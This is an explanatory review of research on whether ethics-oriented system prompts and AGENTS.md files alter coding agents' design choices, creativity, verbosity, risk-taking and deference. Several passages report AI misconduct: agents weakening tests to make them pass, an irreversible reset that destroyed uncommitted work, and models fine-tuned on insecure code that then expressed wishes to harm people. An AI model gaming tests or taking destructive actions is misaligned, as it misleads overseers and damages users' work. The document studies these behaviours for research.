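# Do ethics-oriented system prompts change AI agents' engineering judgment and creativity?

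## What an ethics-oriented prompt is and what counts as spillover

An ethics-oriented prompt is standing text that gives an AI system moral values, duties or a good character to work by. AI companies write such text into their products, and many users write their own. Both now do this for coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code in repeated steps. A developer might write that the agent should be honest, respect users' privacy and think of whoever has to maintain the code later.

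Most of a coding agent's work has no obvious moral side. The agent chooses between two algorithms, decides how many tests to write, or patches an old function instead of replacing it. The moral text is still in the model's context while it makes these choices. The text may have no effect on them, or it may make the agent more cautious, wordier, less inventive or quicker to agree with the user, none of which the developer asked for. Spillover here means a change of this kind, on a task with no moral content, that was neither requested in the prompt nor needed to follow it. Few experiments test moral instructions on coding directly, so much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as value statements that are not moral, personas (described identities, such as a job or a life story), emotional framing, and training.

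### Where standing text enters a coding agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. A language model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. Suppose a user types that the date parser fails on leap years. The harness combines the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's message into one long text and passes it to the model. The model responds with a command, such as one to open the parser's source file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats through an edit and a test run until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. *Harness Engineering* describes one research system, Mini-SWE-Agent, that does all this in only about 100 lines, with the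 command line as its only tool.

Apart from what the model learned in training, its values and its bug report both reach it as text in the context. This text can enter at three points. The system prompt comes before the conversation and is usually written by the company. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in the project and is written by developers. The user's request comes last.

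The same sentence about honesty may have more effect in one of these places than in another. Every item in the prompt of OpenAI's agent Codex has a role, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* ranks these roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, but as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says strict compliance with the file isn't guaranteed, especially if its instructions are vague or conflicting.

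Placement can also remove other instructions from the prompt. Claude Code lets users add an "output style" to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a custom style by default removes the standard software-engineering instructions, including those on how far a change should reach and on running tests before declaring the work complete. A developer who used this feature to give the agent a kinder character might see worse-tested code and wrongly attribute it to the new character instead of the missing test instructions.

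### What companies and developers write there

Companies' system prompts mostly describe the agent's working character. Vaughan (2026), in *The DNA of Coding Agents*, compared the opening lines of several of these prompts. Claude Code's is neutral, "an interactive agent that helps users with software engineering tasks", while Codex's gives the agent a personality, "You are a deeply pragmatic, effective software engineer." A later Codex model had two personalities, which GitCode's *Open Interpreter 的 Pragmatic 人格提示词* compares. The pragmatic one values clarity, pragmatism and rigor, while the friendly one values empathy, collaboration and ownership, and gives team morale the same weight as code quality. Empathy is close to a moral value, but rigor is a professional one. OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex also includes the instruction to "optimize for correctness, clarity, and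 reliability over speed", which is engineering guidance with no moral wording.

Some developers do give AI agents ethical guidance, in the ordinary sense of the word. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for AGENTS.md files with such guidance, read through 25 repositories (shared project folders) and picked six examples. One project has its agent "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". Another supplies names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel as test data, so that the agent can check whether equally qualified people get different outcomes. A third forbids "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions". The six examples are illustrations, and they can't show how common ethical guidance is because the search was for files that contained it.

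In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) measured how often configuration files contain ethics-related statements. They collected 40,079 files from 8,893 public GitHub repositories, split them into sections and had two language models compare each section with Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. A file counted if either model flagged any part of it. By this measure, 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories contained at least one ethics-related statement. Judged against human labels, weighted to match the whole collection, about 85% of the flagged files were flagged correctly, and the models caught about 89% of the files that contained such a statement.

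The 39.4% figure is good evidence that developers write ethically relevant rules for agents, but rather weak evidence that they commonly give agents a moral outlook. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of files, transparency in 16.0%, privacy and security in 15.1%, and reliability and safety in 14.4%. Human, social and environmental wellbeing, probably the principle closest to what most people mean by good character, appeared in 0.6%. When Gao and colleagues read a sample closely, they found concrete rules: get a human's approval before pushing code, keep passwords out of the logs, never "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass". They note that some of this may be good engineering practice that happens to match a principle. Warmer passages, such as a reminder that people who report bugs are "real people who took time to file issues", are the exception.

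Spillover also depends on where the rules are placed. Text in a project-wide context file is present for every task, including unrelated ones, while the text of a skill (a procedure that loads in full only when the agent needs it) can't affect tasks that don't use it. Ethics-related statements appeared in 37.1% of project-wide context files, 55.8% of skills, and 64.2% of files for subagents (helpers that handle one side task).

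### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer adds a moral paragraph to an instruction file and the agent's code changes. At least four things could have happened.

A change in an agent's code may be the intended effect of an ethics prompt rather than spillover. Suppose the prompt is about respecting users' privacy, and the developer asks for a log of failed sign-ins. If the agent records the time and error code but leaves out the email addresses, the prompt has had its intended moral effect, even though the only visible result is a slightly different line of code. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that ethics can't be separated from ordinary software work. They give similar cases that look like implementation details, such as how long a new feature keeps user data and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. A clean test for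 spillover therefore needs a task where privacy, honesty and harm aren't at stake, such as packing circles into a square.

Or the ethics paragraph may have contained engineering advice in moral language, which the agent followed. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short value statements derived from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The statement closest to ethics, labelled "transcendence", concerns "the good of everyone the work reaches", but it also includes the phrase "one rule for every case, not a table tuned case by case". An agent that then packs circles with a single general method, instead of separate settings for each number of circles, has followed a technical instruction, whether or not concern for strangers influenced it.

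The length of a prompt could also explain a change in the agent's work. Every added line takes up context, and Anthropic warns that instruction files of more than 200 lines may reduce adherence. If an agent skips the tests when a page of moral prose sits above the line "run the tests before committing", a page about seabirds might have had the same effect. Evidence on the overall effect of instruction files is mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an evaluation from ETH Zurich in which such files tended to lower task success and raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. Treude and colleagues cite a different evaluation, in which AGENTS.md files cut running time and the amount of text processed without hurting the work. Neither evaluation isolates the effect of length, because the content of real instruction files can also affect the results.

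Spillover proper is a change in the agent's work that nobody asked for and that the values in the prompt don't require. Suppose the developer writes only that the agent should be kind, truthful and fair, and asks it to speed up a sorting routine that handles random numbers. If the agent would otherwise replace the algorithm, but with this ethics paragraph in its prompt keeps the old one and adjusts a few settings, that change is spillover, whether it makes the result better or worse.

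The border between obedience and spillover is blurry because words like "careful" and "responsible" have both a moral and a technical meaning. A workable rule is to count a change as obedience if a competent programmer could point to the words in the prompt that called for it. By that rule, if an agent told to be "responsible" writes twice as many tests, that is probably obedience, but a switch to shorter variable names would be spillover.

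An experimenter can rule out the other three explanations one at a time, by choosing a task with no moral content, removing technical advice from the prompt, and comparing the prompt with irrelevant text of the same length. Spillover is the effect that remains after these controls. It is easy to overestimate, because a flaw in any of them will look like spillover.

### What to measure

"Engineering judgment and creativity" is too vague to count. Five outcomes stand in for it here, and each has at least one reasonable measure.

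- Design choices are decisions about how a program works, above all which algorithm it uses. Reviewers can sort finished programs into families and count them. Liang and colleagues used language models as reviewers to do this for a contest problem about drawing a fishing net around mackerel while leaving out sardines. Some programs built the net out of columns, and others searched over free-form regions.
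- Creativity means the range of ideas the agent tries, whether or not they pay off. One measure is the number of distinct methods that enter the working program over a run.
- Verbosity is how much the agent writes. Lines of code are the obvious measure, but they can mislead. On a task of matching product records, programs from runs with an irrelevant text averaged 2,182 lines, against 507 in the runs without it. A standard measure of complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, differed far less (266 against 232).
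- Risk-taking is accepting a chance of damage in return for speed or a better result. An experimenter can count how often the agent takes an irreversible step without asking, such as a reset that wipes out uncommitted work. Gao and colleagues found a project that blocks exactly this command because it had destroyed work several times. Trying a strange new algorithm in a scratch copy is creative but hardly risky.
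- Deference is following a user or a written instruction where the agent's own assessment points elsewhere. For users, one can have somebody confidently blame the wrong function for a bug, and count how often the agent edits that function after finding the real fault. Cheong and colleagues have a case for written instructions: the file confines the agent to one directory, and the agent notices a hard-coded password just outside it.

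Program quality is a separate outcome, usually measured by a held-out score, which is the program's score on test cases the agent could not see while working. In the circle-packing task of Liang and colleagues, the agent improved its program on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, and a separate scorer ran the program on even numbers from 26 to 100. Hidden cases matter because a program can do well on visible ones by memorising them. The worst program in the product-matching task relied on a table of word frequencies from the visible records, and the table's vocabulary overlapped only partly with that of the hidden data.

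The irrelevant text of similar length is a placebo prompt, like the sugar pill in a drug trial. Liang and colleagues' placebo has 132 words in three bullet points, the same layout as their value statements, on subjects like "the smell of rain on warm stone". If a moral text and the placebo change the code equally, the moral content probably wasn't the cause. No placebo is completely empty, though, and this one conveys a mood.

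Agents also vary a great deal from run to run, so a comparison needs several runs on each side and a way to summarise them. A common summary is Cliff's delta. Take every run from group A, pair it with every run from group B, and see which scored higher:

δ = (pairs that A wins − pairs that B wins) / (all pairs)

Comparing each of ten A runs with each of ten B runs gives 100 pairs. If A wins 80 and B wins 20, with no ties, delta is (80 − 20)/100, or +0.60. So +0.60 means A wins 80% of the pairs, not 60%. A delta of +1 means every A run beat every B run, and 0 means A and B win equally often.

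Liang and colleagues compared ten runs on the fishing-net problem under a value statement that favours bold rewrites with ten control runs, and found a delta of +0.60. The control runs used the same instruction file, but with a single sentence denying the agent any inherent values in place of the value statement. Scores averaged 571,927 with the value statement and 550,220 in the control runs, a gap of about 4%. Delta measures how often runs in one group beat runs in the other, but not by how much, so a large delta can go with a small practical gain. It can also point the opposite way from the averages. On a task of finding formulas that fit data, the "transcendence" runs had a delta of +0.36 over the same control, equivalent to 68 wins in 100 comparisons if there were no ties, but their average score was lower, at 2.96 against 3.32. A few very bad runs are enough to cause this.

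## Three accounts of what value instructions do to engineering work

Researchers have given at least three accounts of how a sentence about values could change an agent's code. The accounts differ in how much spillover they predict will remain once the controls are in place. On the steering view, the agent uses the values to decide whatever the task leaves open. On the wording view, the change comes from task-relevant words and the length of the text, and moral tone adds little. On the shared-character view, the model infers a whole character from a few cues, so a moral cue also affects its other traits.

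### Values as a guide to open choices

The steering view starts from how little a task specifies. As Liang and colleagues point out, a score tells a coding agent what counts as an improvement but very little about how to get one. The agent still has to pick which part of the program to rewrite, whether to replace an algorithm or tune it, and when to throw a change away. Without further guidance, the model's existing dispositions settle these choices. So a developer who leaves values out of the instruction file doesn't get a neutral agent, only one that follows the habits it picked up in training. (The view's name has nothing to do with the laboratory technique also called steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity directly.)

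Liang and colleagues define a value statement as "task-general guidance" for these open decisions. They use values instead of more rules because, in Schwartz's theory, a value is a goal that holds across situations. The same text can therefore serve an agent that packs circles and one that plays Tetris, while a rule about circle sizes is useless for Tetris. Schwartz's values also come in opposed pairs, such as openness to change and conservation, so an experimenter can test each statement against its opposite.

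If this account is right, value instructions should have larger effects when the agent has more freedom, because an agent that may replace the whole program has more choices to make than one that may only adjust its settings. The effects should also accumulate, because each session starts from the code the last one saved. An early preference for one family of algorithms would then shape all later work built on it.

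Tasks clearly leave choices open, but moral text may not be specific enough to settle an engineering choice. Liang and colleagues used an instruction file to direct their agents, in every round, to choose the one change that "most advances your values". An ordinary AGENTS.md file with a paragraph on honesty has no such line, and an agent might never connect honesty with the choice of a search algorithm. Their evidence therefore concerns value statements that agents were made to consult, and only one of those statements was close to ethics.

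### Wording that matches the grader

The wording view grew out of doubts about personas. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, including lawyer, mother and software engineer, on open models such as Llama 3, using 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions. No role reliably beat having no role. Attempts to predict which role would help with which question often did no better than picking at random. Those models are old, and a defender of the steering view could object that multiple-choice questions leave no room for values to affect the answer. Still, the doubts have persisted, and Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* advises users that clear instructions, context and examples help more than a role label.

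Chris Santiago's project *LLM Preamble* turns this doubt into a positive account of how a coding agent's system prompt, which Santiago calls a "preamble", affects its code. Santiago writes, "What's enumerated moves; what isn't, doesn't," meaning that a preamble changes only the qualities it lists. Suppose the grader rewards documentation and the handling of unusual inputs. A preamble that lists those qualities should raise the score, while one that lists compactness and speed should lower it, even though the agent followed it exactly. On this account, the best preamble depends on the grader.

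In *Attention allocation*, Santiago argues that a model can put only a limited amount of output and care into a program, and that the preamble directs where they go. The argument tries to rule out expert tone as the cause of better code. In Santiago's tests, an expert-sounding preamble that listed qualities the grader ignores clearly lowered the score, though it should have helped if expert tone improved code by itself. A flat list of the qualities the grader scores, with no expert tone, did about as well as the best preamble. This second result is weaker evidence, because the flat list's score was also statistically indistinguishable from the score with no preamble.

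The wording view could also explain earlier findings that personas change a model's style but don't improve its accuracy. In *Related Work*, Santiago suggests that the personas may have failed to improve accuracy because they never mentioned it. A prompt requiring rigorous correctness could in principle improve accuracy too.

However, Santiago's two formulations don't quite agree. "What isn't, doesn't" implies that unlisted qualities don't change, but a limited budget implies that attention to the listed qualities takes attention away from something else, which Santiago describes as "whatever the model would otherwise have done". If the budget is limited, even the wording view allows a kind of spillover. A long passage on fairness might leave the agent with less attention for tests, because of its length rather than its moral content.

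One of Santiago's own results fits the wording view poorly. A prompt that cast the model as a junior developer led to worse code than no prompt, although it listed no qualities to favour or neglect. Santiago grants that this result has a different mechanism, a downward shift in the model's style, which looks a lot like the model playing a junior developer.

### A character inferred from a few cues

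The shared-character view treats that kind of role-play as the normal case. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view, bringing together versions of the idea that several earlier writers had proposed.

Marks and colleagues begin their argument with pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. People wrote most of that text and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires modeling people. In their example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model must track what David wants and that Linda doesn't know it. By the end of pre-training, it can simulate a huge range of characters.

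Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reward the answers they like. According to Marks and colleagues, this second phase mostly refines how the model represents one character, the Assistant, using what it learned in the first phase. They recommend predicting how an AI assistant will behave in a new situation by asking what the Assistant would do.

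The formal statement of *the persona selection model* puts this in terms of probability. The model starts with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example counts as evidence, raising the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowering the weight of the others. What remains after training is still a range of possible characters, so text supplied at run time can shift the weights again. This last step extends the argument from training to system prompts. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

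P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

An example with invented numbers shows how spillover would arise. Suppose that 40% of the characters the model could plausibly play as the Assistant are notably kind. Of the kind ones, 70% double-check their work, and of the rest, 40% do. The overall chance of double-checking is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52%. If a moral sentence in the system prompt raises the share of kind characters to 90%, the chance of double-checking becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 67%, even though the prompt doesn't mention checking. If kind and unkind characters double-checked equally often, the moral sentence would not change the rate of double-checking, so the view depends on which traits go together in the model.

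Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* why a model would need to guess at the rest of a character. Developers can't specify how the Assistant should behave in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about human behaviour. The steering view begins with much the same gap in guidance, and on that view the stated values fill it. On the shared-character view, the model fills the gap with its picture of the sort of person who would hold those values.

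The best-known support for this account comes from training, not prompts. Marks and colleagues cite models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people, and a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said there were 38 US states. They argue that in both cases someone who does the first thing is more likely to do the second. The wider hostility didn't appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, which fits the account well, since writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's own models. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, it might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about people's needs.

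A system prompt may be weaker evidence of character than training is, because an instruction to be kind shows what the developer wants but doesn't establish that the Assistant is kind. The form of the text may also matter. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a persona experiment on code generation, rests on the idea that a bare label such as "you are a librarian" leads the model to react to the keyword, while a full description of a person makes it infer how that person would behave. If so, a life story should produce more spillover than a one-line rule.

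A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* raised a more basic objection, that the theory could explain opposite results equally well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained, so the theory could also have explained the models staying friendly. A co-author replied that the training examples looked egregious because the security holes were inserted for no apparent reason, and that the bird names could hardly point to the present day. The reader disputed the first point and largely granted the second. The reader's proposed remedy of making predictions before the results are in seems right in any case, since such predictions are much stronger evidence than explanations found afterwards.

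### One request, three sets of predictions

Suppose an instruction file contains the sentence "Care for everyone affected by your work." A developer asks the agent to add retries because calls to the payment provider sometimes time out. The developer says the project has no helper function for this, so the agent should write the retry loop from scratch. But the agent finds such a function while reading the code.

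A timeout during a payment doesn't show whether the charge failed or went through and only the reply was lost, so retrying without a safeguard may charge the customer twice. The usual safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every attempt so that the provider can recognise a repeat and not charge again. The developer's request doesn't cover duplicate charges, how many attempts to make, how long to wait between them, or what the customer sees in the meantime.

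On the steering view, the instruction to care determines what the agent does on exactly these points. The agent includes the key because customers need it, and it spaces out its attempts to reach a struggling server because that helps the provider's other clients. (The "transcendence" statement used by Liang and colleagues has a similar line about taking no more than your share of a shared machine.) The program gets longer where these protections need code. But the developer has already decided that the agent should write a new loop, so the agent writes one regardless of the value.

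On the wording view, "care for everyone" doesn't name any quality of code, so the agent should write the same program it would have written anyway. A strong agent may well include the key. If the developer wrote "prevent duplicate charges, stop after four attempts, test the timeout case", all three features should become more likely, whether or not the prompt opens with a moral statement.

On the shared-character view, the agent acts as a caring programmer would. It protects the customer, but it probably also writes friendlier error messages and fuller comments, and is reluctant to change code that works. Whether it would defer to the developer is less clear, because a kind colleague might avoid contradicting the developer about the helper, while a conscientious one would speak up. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that social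 warmth and intellectual competence are two main axes of a small model's trait representations. If a moral cue mostly moves the agent along the warmth axis, the agent could become more agreeable without becoming a better engineer.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns when it disagrees with a fix, then make the fix the way the user wants. A Claude agent that mentions the helper but still writes the loop may only be doing what it was trained to do, so an experimenter would have to compare it with the same agent without the moral sentence. The table gives the expected change relative to that baseline.

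| Outcome | Steering view | Wording view | Shared-character view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | More likely to use a key against double charges and longer waits between attempts | No change from the moral content | More likely to use the key, and to show other habits of a caring programmer, such as friendly error messages |
| Length | Longer where a protection needs code | No change from the moral content; a very long text may crowd out tests or comments | Longer throughout, if the model links care with thoroughness |
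| Risk | Less risk to customers; no change in harmless experiments | No change unless the text lists a danger to avoid | Less risk of all kinds, if the model links kindness with caution |
| Deference | No change, since the developer has settled who writes the loop | No change unless the text asks for objections | More if the model links kindness with agreeableness, less if it links kindness with candour |

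The idempotency key is the most important engineering decision in this example, but it's a poor test of spillover. Caring for customers plainly requires it, so an agent that adds it because of the moral sentence is obeying the prompt. The mistake about the helper is a better test, because no customer is worse off if the project ends up with two retry functions.

### Where the views part

A placebo prompt is the most direct way to separate the views, provided that the moral text contains no engineering advice. The steering and shared-character views both predict that a paragraph about care will change the code in ways that an equally long paragraph about the weather won't. The wording view predicts no such difference. In practice, it is hard to keep engineering advice out of the moral text. The openness statement that Liang and colleagues used recommends "a rewrite, a new representation, a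 different algorithm", so the wording view can explain its effects just as easily. Their placebo is also a problem because, on the shared-character view, its mood suggests a character too, and that character might have working habits.

The views also differ about behaviour that the text never mentions. The strict wording view predicts no change, and the budget reading predicts that such behaviour will mostly get worse because attention goes elsewhere. The steering view allows changes wherever the stated value gives a reason for them, as with the longer waits between payment attempts. Only the shared-character view predicts changes where the value gives no reason either way. If the sentence about care made the agent try fewer odd algorithms in a scratch copy, where a failure would hurt nobody, that would be hard to explain on the other two accounts.

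The shared-character view also predicts which behaviours should change together, and these may differ between models. Suppose researchers measured how strongly two models link kindness with agreeableness internally, before running any coding task. The same moral sentence should then make the agent more deferential in the model with the stronger link than in the other. The other two views give no reason to expect this. Because the link would be measured before the behaviour, a positive result would also partly answer the complaint that the persona selection model can explain anything.

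## A controlled test of value statements in a coding agent

Liang and colleagues ran a placebo-controlled comparison. They gave a coding agent one of six short texts, had it improve programs for six tasks, and examined both the scores and the code. Four of the texts were value statements, but only the one about the good of other people is close to an ethics prompt, so most of their evidence concerns values in general.

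### Schwartz's two axes

The value statements are based on a theory that arranges ten basic values in a circle (Schwartz, 2022). Neighbouring values are compatible, while opposite values conflict because an act that serves one tends to hinder the other.

The circle has two axes. One opposes openness to change (independent thought and readiness for change) to conservation (order, self-restriction and preserving the past). The other opposes self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests, and success and dominance over others) to self-transcendence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the welfare and interests of others. A programmer who can't decide whether to replace an old payroll system or patch it is torn between openness and conservation, while one tempted to take credit for a colleague's fix is torn between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

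Prompts can move language models along the same axes, at least in questionnaires. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven open models psychological tests after prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." All seven models' answers reproduced the circle. Qwen3-235B, for instance, tended to agree less under conservation prompts with statements it agreed with under openness prompts.

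Programming is a harder test than a questionnaire, which a model can fill in largely by repeating the values in its prompt. According to Schwartz, a value influences action when it is important to the person and relevant to the situation. Openness is plainly relevant to choosing between an old algorithm and a new one, but it's much less obvious how concern for strangers is relevant to packing circles into a square.

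### How each run worked

The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each run had 15 rounds. At the start of a round, the harness restored the project to its last saved version, reloaded the instruction file and opened a new session of up to 30 minutes. The agent read its notes on recent rounds, picked one change, made it, checked it with a scorer it could see, wrote a new note and saved its work. It remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so ideas carried over only through the saved code and notes. After the run, a separate program scored every saved version on hidden cases. Each combination of six texts and six tasks was run ten times, for a total of 360 runs and 5,400 rounds.

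The value statements are between 133 and 137 words long. Under openness, the agent should keep several approaches under consideration, prefer a rewrite or a different algorithm to a small adjustment, and treat "good enough" as failure. Under conservation, it should take the smallest well-tested step, reuse what already works, and regard a solved problem as done. Under enhancement, it should aim to beat a record that others have set.

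Liang and colleagues' version of self-transcendence, which they call Transcendence, mixes moral and technical advice. The moral advice is that strangers count as much as people one can picture, and that being useful matters more than getting credit. The technical advice is to write a program that a person could follow, let the data determine its numbers, use one rule for every case, and take no more than the agent's share of a shared machine. Schwartz's definition of self-transcendence contains nothing about programs or machines. Liang and colleagues drafted the statements from Schwartz's accounts with the help of a language model and then edited them by hand, so the technical advice is their interpretation of what concern for others means in programming.

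The two remaining texts are controls. One is the placebo about rain, birdsong and winter light, and the other is the sentence "You do not have any inherent values." That sentence is an odd baseline, because the agent is still instructed in the same file to choose the change that most advances its values. On the shared-character view, denying values might also suggest a character, perhaps that of an indifferent tool. A file that never mentioned values would have been a useful third control, since it would match the ordinary case of a developer who leaves them out.

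Every run, including the controls, had the same fixed ethical rules, which forbade the agent to fabricate a result, report a number it hadn't checked, or weaken a test to make it pass. The experiment therefore measures what a value statement adds to an agent that already has rules about honesty. It can't show the effect of adding the rules themselves.

The tasks suit a test of spillover because none has moral content. Four are the fishing-net problem (from a collection called ALE-Bench), circle packing, product matching and finding formulas that fit data. The other two are games, and the agent writes a program for each that has one second of processor time per game. In 2048, the program slides numbered tiles around a small board, and equal tiles merge. In a hard version of Tetris, only the awkward S and Z pieces appear, with no preview of the next one.

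### Openness helped and conservation hurt

Liang and colleagues put the scores from all six tasks on a common scale and pooled them. Against the no-values control, openness had a delta of +0.38, so an openness run outscored a control run in about 69% of pairs, ignoring ties. Conservation had a delta of −0.27 and transcendence −0.16. Enhancement (+0.08) and the placebo (−0.06) made little difference.

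To see how easily chance could produce such gaps, the researchers shuffled the labels on the runs thousands of times. The p value is the share of shuffles in which the averages differed by at least as much as they did with the real labels. It was 0.003 for conservation, 0.043 for transcendence and below 0.001 for openness.

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, but testing four value statements gives four chances of a false positive, and the published p values are not corrected for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0125. Openness and conservation still meet it, but transcendence does not. Averaging each run's score over all 15 rounds makes the result for transcendence slightly worse (delta = −0.27, p = 0.014), but it still narrowly misses the stricter threshold. So the evidence that a statement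 about the good of others lowers scores overall is rather weak.

The difference between openness and conservation is much better supported. On the fishing-net problem, every openness run outscored every conservation run (delta = +1.00). The openness runs averaged 571,927, above the 566,997 scored by the winning human entry in the original programming contest. The conservation runs averaged 511,544, about 7% below the control.

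Conservation agents kept working, but on smaller changes, so the difference doesn't seem to come from their giving up early. Their text did encourage them to stop once a problem was solved, but on the fishing-net problem they called the visible scorer about 50 times per run, compared with 33 for openness agents. They cost somewhat less to run, at about $25 per run against $31.

Chance still affected the result of any single run more than the value statement did. On every task, the gap between the best and worst individual runs was much larger than the spread of the six group averages. A developer who adds a value statement and runs the agent once or twice would learn very little from the result.

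### Concern for others had mixed results

The pooled figure for transcendence hides effects in opposite directions. In the table, higher scores are better throughout, and a positive delta favours transcendence.

| Task | Transcendence score | No-values score | Placebo score | Delta against no values | Delta against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing net | 559,474 | 550,220 | 549,616 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
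| Circle packing | 4.43 | 3.72 | 3.56 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Product matching | 0.594 | 0.637 | 0.649 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 2048 | 78,627 | 126,177 | 103,561 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Finding formulas | 2.96 | 3.32 | 3.28 | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| Tetris | 180.4 | 200.1 | 197.6 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The most striking result is the drop on 2048, where the average transcendence score was 38% below the control (p < 0.001). Of the 24 comparisons between a value statement and the control on a single task, only this one would remain statistically significant after correcting for all 24.

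But runs with the placebo, a text about rain and birdsong, also scored lower than the control on 2048. That drop accounts for nearly half of the gap between transcendence and the control. Transcendence still scored 24% lower than the placebo, but the p value for that difference is 0.069. Either irrelevant text harms performance on this task, or the control runs happened to do well. In both cases, the comparison with the control exaggerates how much the content of the statement mattered.

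The same pattern holds across the whole table. The unweighted average of the six deltas against the placebo is −0.05 for transcendence, which is close to zero, and +0.42 for openness. Liang and colleagues did not publish a pooled comparison of the value statements with the placebo. These averages are only a rough substitute, but they give little support to the idea that moral content makes programs worse in general.

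The technical advice in the statement may explain some of the individual results. "One rule for every case" is good advice for circle packing, which measures how well a program handles new numbers of circles. On 2048, a program plays better if it uses its whole second to look further ahead, and an agent that followed the line about shared machines might write a program that leaves some of that time unused. Or trying to write a program that people can follow may have kept the agent from using the large learned tables that the best 2048 program relied on.

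These are guesses, and the matching task results count against the one about circle packing. All the hidden products in that task are new to the program, so a general rule should have helped there too, yet transcendence runs scored below both controls. Liang and colleagues didn't remove lines from the statement to see which of them mattered. A more informative test for ethics prompts would split the statement into two files, one with the lines about strangers and credit and the other with the lines about rules, numbers and machine time. If the technical half alone reproduced the results, there would be no reason to attribute them to the moral half.

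### What the agents built

The value statements changed the programs more consistently than they changed the scores. On the fishing-net problem, programs written under openness statements averaged 1,771 lines, while those written under conservation statements averaged 395. Programs written under transcendence statements averaged 835 lines, slightly fewer than the control average of 949.

On all six tasks, openness led to longer programs than the control and conservation to shorter ones, although the conservation average for product matching was only one line shorter. Transcendence programs were slightly shorter than the control's on five tasks, but the difference was significant only on Tetris. The study therefore doesn't show that concern for others makes an agent write more. This is mild evidence against the idea that a caring character makes an agent more thorough in general, although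 the transcendence statement also favoured simple, readable programs, which could have cancelled such an effect.

The longer programs differed from the shorter ones in more than length. A fishing-net program can build its net from vertical columns, adjusting the top and bottom of each, which is simple but rules out many shapes. It can also divide the sea into small cells and search for any connected region of them. Some programs began that search with a graph cut, a method that finds the lowest-weight boundary between cells to include and cells to leave out.

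All ten openness programs used free-form regions or graph cuts, and all ten conservation programs used columns. The other groups had a mix of both approaches. For every text that produced both, the free-form and graph-cut programs scored higher on average. So openness probably raised the score here by leading the agent to a better kind of algorithm, rather than by making it more careful or hard-working.

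The difference was subtler in circle packing. Most programs refined their packings the same way, by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem and adjusting the circles to match. But to produce the packings they refined, most openness programs kept a population of candidates or combined parts of different packings, and no conservation program did either.

Liang and colleagues also had language models review how the programs developed on these two tasks. The reviewers labelled each round with substantial algorithm work as exploration (trying a new mechanism), exploitation (refining an existing one), or both. Openness runs spent a larger share of their rounds exploring than conservation runs, and brought more methods into the working program, mostly early on. The labels may not be entirely independent of the values, because the reviewers read journals in which the agents had to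 explain what part their values had played, and could often have guessed which text a run had used.

Two language-model reviewers rated how easy the final code would be to maintain. On both tasks, openness programs received lower average ratings than conservation programs, though the ratings overlapped considerably. The held-out score doesn't measure maintainability. Nobody has to maintain a contest program afterward, but a company that had to might well prefer the 395-line program to the 1,771-line one and accept a lower score.

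If the steering view is right, early choices should accumulate, because each round builds on saved code. To test whether programs written under different texts became less alike over the rounds, Liang and colleagues compared them on features such as function length, nesting and naming. For each program, they found the five most similar programs for the same task and calculated the share written under the same text. By chance, this share would be about 15%. It was 18% to 29% after the first round, depending on the task, and 23% to 38% after the last.

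Differences in program length explain much of this. After adjusting for length, similarity within groups was still above chance on every task except circle packing. But on the fishing-net problem, the adjusted figure was 20% in both the first and last rounds, so the groups there grew apart mainly because some programs became longer than others.

### How much of this was obedience

Most of the effect of openness and conservation wasn't spillover in the sense used here. Each value statement opens by repeating the file's instruction to choose the change that most advances the agent's values. The openness statement favours new algorithms over small adjustments, and the conservation agent's instructions favour "the proven approach over a novel one". A competent programmer can therefore point to the words that called for an openness agent to abandon columns for free-form regions, or for a conservation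 agent to keep them.

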